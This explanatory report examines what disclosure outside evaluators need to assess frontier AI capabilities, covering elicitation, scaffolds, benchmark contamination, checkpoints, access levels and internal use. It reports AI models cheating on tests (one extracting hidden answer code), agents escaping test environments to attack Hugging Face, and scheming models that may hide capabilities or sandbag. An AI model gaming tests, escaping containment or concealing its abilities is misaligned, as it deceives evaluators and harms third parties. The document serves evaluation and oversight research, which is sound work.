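# What disclosure evaluators need to assess the capabilities of AI systems

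## How outsiders test an AI model's capabilities

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as whether it can break into a company's network. Whether the model would try to do so without being asked is a question about its tendencies, which require a different kind of test. Developers run capability evaluations on their own models and use the results to decide which precautions each model needs. Outside evaluators run them too, partly because a company has a conflict of interest when it grades its own product. They are at a disadvantage because the developer knows how it trained the model and decides how much of that to tell them.

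### From a threat to a score

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for evaluating an existing model. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for that harm, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. Proxy tasks are necessary because testing for large-scale harm directly would be unsafe.

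A test from December 2026 follows this pattern. The threat was an AI model that attacks a company's network without human help. The proxy was Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network that the UK government's AI Security Institute built with stronger security than its earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models solved the simulation in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute concluded that the models can compromise a fairly secure network unaided. It had turned off their cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the version the public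 uses. The simulation also had no live security team, so the result does not show how the models would do against one. In addition, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute lists elicitation methods: rewording prompts, adjusting settings that affect the output, training the model further on the subject of the test (fine-tuning), bypassing its safeguards, and building a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

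The scaffold alone can change a model's score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on one benchmark, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, under two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The other used features that OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations. The best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other. At low reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. ARC Prize publishes both sets of results because the standard scaffold allows a fair comparison between companies, but the scores it produces are far too low as estimates of what GPT-6 Astra can do.

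Scoring can be simple. In a capture-the-flag task, the model either finds the "flag" hidden in a target computer system or it doesn't. Open-ended answers need human experts, or a second AI model that grades them against the experts' criteria. But even pass-or-fail tasks can go wrong, as METR (2026) found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, measures a "time horizon": roughly, how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before the model's success rate drops to half. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The same data then gave three very different answers:

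| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It judged from the long-term trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

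The AI Security Institute's quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Its deepest tests, in which experts probe the model by hand, can take several weeks. The institute plans to start the longer tests when the quick ones find something concerning, so it may never closely examine a capability that the quick tests miss.

### What a failed test proves

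Evaluators can conclude more from a model's success on a test than from its failure. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, provided that it didn't cheat or get help from the test setup. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the AI Security Institute examined for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. Evaluators can, however, review how a model succeeded. When a model fails, either it lacks the capability or the evaluators did not manage to draw it out, and the failed attempts may look the same in both cases. A false negative is a test result that marks a capability as absent when the model has it.

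How strongly a failed test suggests that a model lacks a capability depends on how reliably the evaluator's methods can elicit that capability. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability, and that a model without it always fails the test. If the evaluator's methods would elicit the capability 90% of the time when it is present, a failed test lowers the probability to about 9%. If they would elicit it only half the time, the same result lowers the probability to 33%. Outsiders can rarely estimate this success rate well without knowing how the developer gets its own best results.

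Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it failed its tests:

- **Threat coverage:** the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- **Proxy validity:** a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail at the real thing. If there is another route to the harm, one that doesn't need the skill under test, the inference breaks.
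- **Adequate elicitation:** the evaluators got close enough to the model's best performance.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions may be defensible for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators have to match what malicious users could find and do, and they can gain an advantage over those users by working with versions that lack safety training and by fine-tuning them. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, since it might find routes that no human considered or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. One is that evaluators can track every change in data, architecture and algorithms that adds to capability, which may be feasible if developers report those changes honestly.

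This conceptual argument, which includes no experiments, sets a high bar. The AI Security Institute sets a lower one for its own tests and considers the science too young to certify any system as safe. A model's failure on a test can be useful evidence without proving that the model lacks the capability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports success rates of 63% on Easy hacking challenges, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard and zero on Elite. The zero might reflect a limit of the model or of the testing, but either way the model solved some challenges at the other three levels.

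### Who tests, and what they receive

Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. It has published what it thinks good testing requires from a developer. It wants access to both the public version of a model and a helpful-only version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, see the company's internal test results, and talk regularly with the staff who know the model best. It wants guarantees that the company will not log the institute's test material. A developer may meet only some of these needs.

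Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, negotiate access case by case. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint (a version of the model saved at one moment in its training) and a "railfree" version. It also received the raw chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it answers), a setup guide for OpenAI's scaffold, and answers to a questionnaire. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further and shared their most capable internal models and non-public facts about how they used and monitored AI.

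*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares different kinds of evaluators. Public bodies are more independent and can use classified information, but their work is expensive. Third parties are more flexible, but those that depend on AI companies for continued work have a reason to produce favourable assessments.

Groups that run public benchmarks usually get much less access. ARC Prize could send its games to GPT-6 Astra and record the moves, but it could not read the hidden reasoning that the second scaffold preserved. Academics have traditionally studied models whose inner workings and training data are public, but with a closed model they often have only the access that any customer has.

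### Kinds of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose title gives their argument, define the main terms:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. This is enough to run a set of test questions or to try to talk a model out of a refusal.
- **Grey-box access** adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The evaluator can then see whether a new wording brings a forbidden answer closer, even while the model still refuses.
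- **White-box access** lets the evaluator inspect and alter the model's internal workings and train it further. Fine-tuning can bring out dormant capabilities that ordinary prompts miss.
- **Outside-the-box information** covers how the developer trained, tested, safeguarded and used the model, which nobody can read off the model itself. With the training data, for example, an evaluator can check whether the model had already seen the test questions.

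Some arrangements don't fit these categories. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, as a customer would, and could not inspect the model's internals. But METR also had access to a version of the model and a view of its reasoning that customers don't get.

Outside evaluators have quickly gained deeper access to AI models. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, tested GPT-4 in 2023 without access to the final version and without doing its own fine-tuning, and said that a reliable judgement would need both. The outside tests that Casper and colleagues knew of as of January 2024 were voluntary and gave testers only black-box access and a little documentation. Apollo Research wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final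 checkpoint, shortly before release. In September 2026, leading companies promised outsiders "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work on those terms. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Outsiders who work inside a company in this way are called embedded evaluators, and their access is meant to approach that of the company's own risk staff. How close it comes is disputed. Researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's version falls far short of what its chief executive had promised.

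### What the developer decides

Anyone can test a released model as the public gets it and publish the score. For anything beyond that, the developer sets the terms:

- **The version.** OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and final launch candidates. An evaluator cannot test a version that the company does not hand over.
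- **The safeguards.** With them on, a refusal can look like an inability. With them off, the score does not describe the public product.
- **The time.** METR had relatively little of it for o3, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, and expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores.
- **The facts supplied.** Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can ask for more access during their six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce may report publicly what OpenAI declined.
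- **The right to publish.** Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. In the GPT-5.6 Sol test, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR says the company's review changed none of its conclusions, but it also warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

There are four main views on how much an evaluator needs to know. The least demanding is that a model's outputs and a few statements from the developer are enough to estimate what the model can do. Anthropic and Apollo Research favour deep, confidential access, in which evaluators see much of what the company's own staff see and then publish their conclusions with as much of the evidence as is safe to share. Others want the evidence made public, because readers cannot check a conclusion whose grounds are secret. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is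 METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that access does little good when the evaluator has close ties to the company, too few staff and no authority that the company cannot revoke.

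## What a test result can hide at each stage, from training to use after release

A test score describes how one version of a model performed on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. To draw a broader conclusion, such as that the public can't use the model to break into a company's network, an evaluator needs other facts, which become available at different times. The developer settles the training data months before it picks the version that outsiders will test, and at release it may not know what tools it will add the following year. Evaluators therefore need disclosure about each stage.

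### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model refuses 40 and solves 30 of the other 60. The evaluator could correctly report a success rate of either 30% of all the tasks or 50% of those the model didn't refuse.

The model solved 30% of all 100 tasks, which measures how often this version, refusals included, does what someone asks if they don't try to get round the refusals. It solved 50% of the tasks it attempted, but using that figure to estimate capability assumes that the refused tasks are about as hard as the attempted ones. A model with safety training will tend to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which could be harder than the rest. Without its refusals, the model might solve none of the 40 refused tasks or all of them, so its success rate on the full set could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

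Suppose the evaluator then learns that 20 of the 30 solved tasks, and none of the other 80 tasks in the set, were in the training data. Leaving those 20 out gives two new figures:

| | All tasks | Attempted tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Including tasks seen in training | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Excluding tasks seen in training | 10 of 80 (12.5%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

The lower figures could be too low, because if the 20 tasks were easier than average, the model might have solved many of them without having seen them before. If it had refused none of the original 100 tasks and seen none of them before, its success rate on them could have been as low as 10% or as high as 70%.

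A helpful-only version would show what the model can do on the 40 refused tasks, and the training data would show that the model had seen 20 of the others, but neither would reveal both problems. Refusals lower the score and prior exposure to tasks raises it, so the original 30% might be close to the truth by chance.

### Test questions in the training data

An evaluator needs to know whether the model's training data included the test questions or their answers. If it did, the score measures memory as well as skill and will usually be too high. Researchers call this contamination, and it happens easily because developers train on huge amounts of public text and code, which can include benchmarks and discussions of them.

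OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark that had been a standard test of programming skill. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by selecting 500 tasks from an older benchmark. Each task comes from a real problem in an open-source Python project. The model gets the problem report and the code as it stood before the repair, and hidden tests check whether the model's own repair works. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

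Faults in the benchmark caused many of the failures. Experienced software engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Some hidden tests required a function name that the problem report didn't mention. Others checked for fixes to problems that the report didn't describe. Such faults lower scores because a model can fail a task even when its fix is correct.

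The models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem report did not explicitly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included information about that setting from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) over 15 turns per task, while another model graded how much information they had about the task. Each model could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem report, for at least some tasks. In one case Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's identification code.

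The two faults interact because a model that remembers the original repair also knows the function name that the hidden tests require. Contamination therefore helps most on tasks that a model without that memory would fail. A model that had never seen the benchmark and failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so a further gain could come from better programming or better recall. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

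OpenAI detected contamination in Anthropic's and Google's models by questioning them, without seeing their training data, so outsiders can sometimes detect it this way. But this method finds only what a model can recite, and a model may have learned from a task without being able to repeat it. OpenAI's audit also did not estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. The developer can check more directly by searching its own training data for the test questions, and can tell the evaluator what it found.

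Evaluators can also use unpublished tests. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks, and in the meantime it moved to SWE-bench Pro, where the same method found fewer and milder cases. When an evaluator runs private tasks on a developer's servers, the tasks stay private only if the developer doesn't keep a copy. The no-logging guarantee that the AI Security Institute asks for would protect them.

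### Checkpoints and private variants

Evaluators also need to know how the version they tested differs from the released one, and how many other versions the developer tried. An early checkpoint will often score lower than the released model because training continues after the test, while a variant the developer picked for its high score will tend to score higher.

In April 2025 Meta obtained a leaderboard ranking that was too high for the model it released. It had entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena's Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers to their prompts. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that this version reached second place. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the version to appeal to human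 voters. LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. Votes also measure which answers people like, and that is only loosely related to what a model can do. Still, anyone who chose Maverick for its second place was getting a different model from the one that earned it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the practice went beyond the Arena. Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him from that interview as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

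Meta had also tested far more versions than the public knew. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million Arena contests and found 27 private Meta variants in the month before the Llama 4 release. Under an unannounced Arena policy, a few large developers could test many variants at once, publish the best score and withdraw the others.

Reporting only the best score from several variants inflates the result even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose ten variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, following a bell curve. The highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the variants' true level, or about two with 27 variants. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning roughly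 64% of contests. In practice, some of the gain may reflect real differences in quality, but that part applies only to the winning variant, and the Arena did not guarantee that the developer sold that version.

Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the Arena. They disclose this and say that Cohere had tested no private variants until they entered some to measure the effect. They propose that the Arena publish every score permanently and cap the number of variants a developer can test at once, for example at three.

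Frequent testing also helps a developer by supplying users' prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. In one of the team's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Unlike ordinary contamination, this kind of training can raise a score even if the model has never seen the test questions. A reader who doesn't know about the training could easily mistake the gain for general ability.

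Versions from the middle of training may also matter because of scheming, the subject of Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or capabilities. If it gets better at hiding during training, its final version may reveal less than a version from halfway through, and a capability test of the final version could then give a false negative.

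Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate checkpoints, training data and a log of how the developer responded to problems. The log would show, for instance, whether the developer reacted to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning. After enough rounds, the chain of thought could become poor evidence of what the model is doing. Apollo is very uncertain about how much easier scheming would be to detect during training than in the final model. It wrote in July 2026 that nobody had yet seen a true schemer emerge in the wild.

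### Refusals, filters, scaffolds and computing budgets

A score also depends on which safeguards were on during the test, which scaffold the model used, and how much time and computing it had. Poor test conditions lower the score and can produce a false negative. But if the evaluator uses a better scaffold than customers have, or turns off safeguards that customers can't bypass, the score will overstate what customers can do with the product.

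Many products supplement the model's refusals with another safeguard, filters, which are separate programs that block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. As Casper and colleagues point out, an evaluator with black-box access can't study the filters separately from the model. Google DeepMind put outside groups in roughly this position when it let them test Gemini 1.0 Ultra before release. They tested a system with safety training and filters in place, and they could not fine-tune the model. They could measure how the safeguarded system behaved, but they had little way to find out what the model could do without its safeguards.

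*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outsiders who test only the commercial product face the same problem. Rate limits also cap the number of requests these testers can send, which may leave them with too few results. If a model's true success rate is 30%, the rate measured on 100 tasks will be within about nine percentage points of it 95% of the time. With 20 tasks, the margin is about 20 points.

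The number of attempts matters even more when success is rare. Suppose a model completes an attack once in every 20 attempts, on average. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has a 60% chance of seeing only failures. With 100 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. An attacker who can make 100 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, would almost always succeed. A report of "no successes" is therefore hard to interpret unless it includes the number of attempts.

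ARC Prize's two sets of scores for GPT-6 Astra showed that the scaffold can matter as much as the model. To match the developer's results, evaluators need to know which features the developer has built for its model and have access to them.

Finding a good setup takes time, and evaluators often have little of it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expect that more time would let evaluators rerun their tests, making them less likely to overstate a danger or miss one.

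### Internal tests and who controls the benchmark

Developers run many tests of their own and choose which results to publish. Evaluators need the other results too, especially any that conflict with the published ones. The direction of any bias in the published results probably depends on what the test is for. Companies want high scores on tests of useful skills, because these attract customers. They have reason to prefer low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a high score may oblige them to take expensive precautions or postpone a release. Selective reporting could therefore make a model look better at mathematics and less able to help build weapons than it is.

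Internal results can also help an outsider interpret a failed test. Suppose an evaluator gets a success rate of 20% on a set of tasks where the developer's own team got 60%. If the team's result is sound, the model can do more than the evaluator got it to do. If both got 20% using different methods, the evaluator can be more confident that this is near the model's limit. Sharing internal results can also help the developer. Charnock and colleagues, who use access to these results as one way to distinguish levels of evaluator access, expect outsiders who see them to find blind spots in the developer's testing and poorly set danger thresholds.

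Evaluators also need to know who paid for a benchmark and who has seen it, as a dispute over FrontierMath showed. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, when other models solved less than 2% of the problems, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

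In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said that Epoch's agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and that Epoch had a separate set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

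None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a company can benefit from seeing a benchmark without training on it, for instance by using the problems to choose between checkpoints or improve a scaffold. A reader who knew about OpenAI's access could have waited for results on the unseen problems before relying on the 25% result.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, below OpenAI's December result. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested. OpenAI may also have used more computing power or a better scaffold, and Epoch had changed the set of problems since then. Each of these differences could explain part of the gap, but the two scores alone don't show how much. Full disclosure of the funding in 2024 would not have explained the gap, because the funding had nothing to do with model versions or computing power.

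### Use inside the company before release

Developers use new models internally before releasing them, sometimes long before. Evaluators need to know when this internal use began, which systems the model could access and which safeguards applied. Without this information, a risk assessment is likely to come too late and understate the risk. A test score may be accurate for the released model even if the most serious risks arose months earlier, in a version that outsiders never tested.

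Apollo Research bases this argument on a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents got out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Apollo says tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is hard to dispute, since an evaluator who arrives shortly before a release can't warn of something a company's models did during earlier internal testing.

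Apollo also wants evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's, but the incident gives less support to that. OpenAI's own employees already had this access. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, OpenAI still missed several chances to spot the activity, the earliest in late May. Embedded evaluators would have been independent and had more time to look for trouble, which might have helped, but this case doesn't show whether they would have noticed the activity. Afterwards, three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to find out what had happened, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

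Apollo gives two further reasons why testing the final checkpoint is not enough. A model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If so, a test of the public version, with its refusals and filters on, will underestimate what the same model can do inside the company.

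METR tried to close this gap with its pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed each company's use of AI from 16 February to 16 March 2026, whether or not a release was due. METR used the models and information it received from the companies to judge whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop. A capability test of a released model could have helped METR judge the agents' means, but METR also needed to know about the companies' security and monitoring to judge their opportunity.

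METR's conclusion covers four weeks, and METR expected rogue deployments to become considerably harder to stop in the following months. The signs that OpenAI missed in late May came about ten weeks after the assessment period ended. Periodic assessments can miss what happens between rounds. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) therefore recommends continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every quarter.

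The embedded pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November partly address this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at the company and look at models during training, testing and internal deployment. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. This is a question about tendencies, so the pilot may reveal little about how capable a model already was when employees started using it.

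### Changes after release

Developers keep changing their models after release, so a test result may not apply to the new version. Evaluators need a record of updates, new tools and further training. New tools and training usually make a system more capable, so an old score will tend to be too low. A new safeguard can reduce what the public can do with the system.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times while keeping the name. Willison (2025) noted that it had received "another update". In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew one version after users complained that it flattered them excessively. Flattery is a tendency rather than a capability, but an update could also have changed the model's capabilities under the same name. Readers of an evaluation of "GPT-4o" would have needed a version number or date to know whether it applied to the model they were using.

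The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists changes that should lead evaluators to test a model again. They include major updates, new tools such as web search, and longer context windows, which let a model take in more text at once. The list also includes fine-tuning services, which let customers train the model further and could change a test result considerably. Casper and colleagues cite research that found fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples removed almost all of a model's safety training. If customers could do the same to the model in the invented example, it might attempt the 40 tasks it had refused.

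The institute's list includes advances by third parties, such as a new scaffold that lets users get more out of an existing model. The developer can't disclose these in advance because it doesn't know about them. Even a complete and honest account at release will go out of date, so evaluators have to keep testing.

The test can change too. An Arena rating depends on which other models a model has competed against. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had stopped using 205 of its 243 public models but officially listed only 47 as retired. They show that such removals can make the ratings less reliable. When a score changes, evaluators need to be able to rerun the old version of the model to find out whether the model or the test is responsible. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after the developer replaces it.

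## The view that model outputs and a few developer statements are enough

Every fact an evaluator asks for takes time to provide and may reveal something the developer wants to keep private. On the least demanding view of disclosure, evaluators can do without most of these facts. They should test what the model does, then ask the developer a few questions about anything they can't learn from the tests.

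### The case for testing outputs

Capabilities show up in behaviour. If a model writes working exploits, it has that ability, whatever an evaluator learns about its training. Facts about training are often weaker evidence. An evaluator who finds virology papers in the training data still doesn't know whether the model learned to use them. Ordinary users and most would-be criminals also see only a model's outputs, so testing the outputs examines what those people could get from it.

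Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum any auditor of an AI system should get. Their paper covers audits in general, including bias audits of hiring software. In their view, an auditor can firmly attribute black-box evidence to the system, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. The developer doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or data, and the same test works on models built in different ways and is cheap enough to repeat often.

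Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and looks for enough evidence to overturn it. If the presumption is that a model succeeds at some attack at least 5% of the time, and attempts are independent, 59 failures in a row are enough to reject it at the usual 5% error rate. Rejecting a success rate of 1% or more takes 299. A black-box evaluator can often run that many attempts at a short task, but more attempts won't make up for a poor scaffold. If the auditor instead presumes that the model lacks the capability, a developer can pass by having its model tested very little.

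Cen and Alur think black-box access is sometimes not enough, because it can't show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. But they think full access to the training process is often unnecessary.

Some developers also doubt that outsiders add much. According to one second-hand account, an employee of a leading lab said external evaluators were very slow and far worse at elicitation than the lab's own staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic has since given outsiders much deeper access.

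The evidence on whether developers or outside evaluators are better at eliciting a model's capabilities is mixed. ARC Prize got far higher scores from GPT-6 Astra when it used features that OpenAI had designed for the model. But when METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold on an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with about 2 hours 40 minutes in METR's usual scaffold. The two sets of tasks were not identical, and METR suspects that OpenAI built Codex for a different style of work. Where company staff get better results, that is a reason for them to share their methods with outside evaluators.

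### Who holds the view, and for which models

Google has come closest to defending output testing as enough in general. While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would "always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call the claim unsubstantiated. The claim is also fairly narrow. Source code alone reveals little about what a trained model can do, so someone could accept Google's claim and still want a helpful-only version of the model or the developer's internal test results.

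Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), a later paper for EU policymakers, went further and proposed judging models by their outputs instead of by their computing power, training data or number of users. It compared this to crash-testing cars. Google wanted access to proprietary systems to remain a last resort. It opposed compulsory outside testing that ignored the level of risk, but accepted that regulators could check companies' self-assessments.

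Google considered it an advantage that benchmarks take a model's safety measures into account. This makes sense for judging a product, but safety measures can hide a capability. They may also not last, because some ways of releasing a model let people remove its filters, as Google itself noted.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practices that its member companies use or are considering, and it ties the depth of an assessment to the risk. For a model far from any dangerous threshold, "targeted confirmation may be sufficient", meaning that an outsider checks some of the developer's work, for example by rerunning tests whose results were surprising or close to a threshold. For a model near or past a threshold, outsiders might also apply their own methods. The Forum wants them to receive only the minimum information necessary. Even the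 lighter check takes more than black-box access, because repeating a test faithfully requires the original prompts, the scoring rules and nearly the same version of the model.

Charnock and colleagues also think black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. But their fairly generous minimum includes a helpful-only version of the model, the chain of thought and at least 20 working days.

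METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 shows how a proportionate evaluation can work. METR had already concluded that GPT-5 and modest improvements on it were unlikely to pose the risks it was studying, so it mainly checked whether the new model was a modest improvement. The new model's time horizon was less than half an hour longer than GPT-5's, in line with the long-term trend, and the evaluation took two weeks.

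But METR relied on OpenAI to tell it whether anything important had changed in the model's training or in what the model was allowed to do. This is the weak point of proportionality, because someone has to establish that an update is minor before choosing a light test, and the developer holds much of the evidence. Output tests can at least catch some mistaken judgments, since a large jump in capability will often show up in the scores.

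### What outsiders have learned through ordinary access

Public benchmark groups have shown that outsiders can compare many companies' models quickly without special help. Vals AI's *GPT 5.1 Codex Max* (2025) reported the model's coding results on 4 December 2025, the day it gives as the release date. The model came third on one coding benchmark and fourth on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI later abandoned. Vals AI's rankings cover well over 100 models.

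Outsiders can also detect a gap between a product's performance and what its developer announced. Epoch AI did this by testing o3 on FrontierMath, although testing alone did not explain the gap.

According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR evaluated several DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement. These examples support the view less than they might seem to, because the developers had published the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which let outsiders inspect and retrain the models without asking anyone.

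The time-horizon trend is perhaps the most useful product of output testing. METR can calculate a model's time horizon without inside information. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes applying the method to other fields, including mathematics contests and simulated robotics. In November 2025, METR used the trend to project a worst-case horizon of about 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, assuming no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing.

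GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested two months after that date, scored about 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted its cheating. The lower figure is below the projection, and the higher one is about 20 times the projection. METR detected the cheating by reading what the model did, but it could not determine from the outputs how capable the model was.

### Adding the model's reasoning and the developer's word

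A stronger version of the view supplements black-box access with the chain of thought and with attestations, which are formal statements the developer makes without providing the underlying evidence. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 is the best-known example. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the evaluation took three weeks, and METR received all the key background information it asked for.

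METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to seriously mislead researchers about its capabilities or sabotage their work, or to survive and spread on its own outside human control. METR expected this to remain true after another improvement about as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. It measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, up from 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. GPT-5 never succeeded on at least seven tasks where METR was confident that the failures reflected real limits.

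These results could have been misleading in several ways that METR could not check from outside. It asked OpenAI about them. The system card summarises six of OpenAI's statements, each of which closes off a possible error:

| What OpenAI stated | What could go wrong if it were false |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. | Low scores could reflect suppression that someone might later undo. |
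| Training put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. | An innocent-looking chain of thought would be poor evidence that the model was trying its best. |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the increase in training compute. | The model might be far more capable than its scores suggested. |
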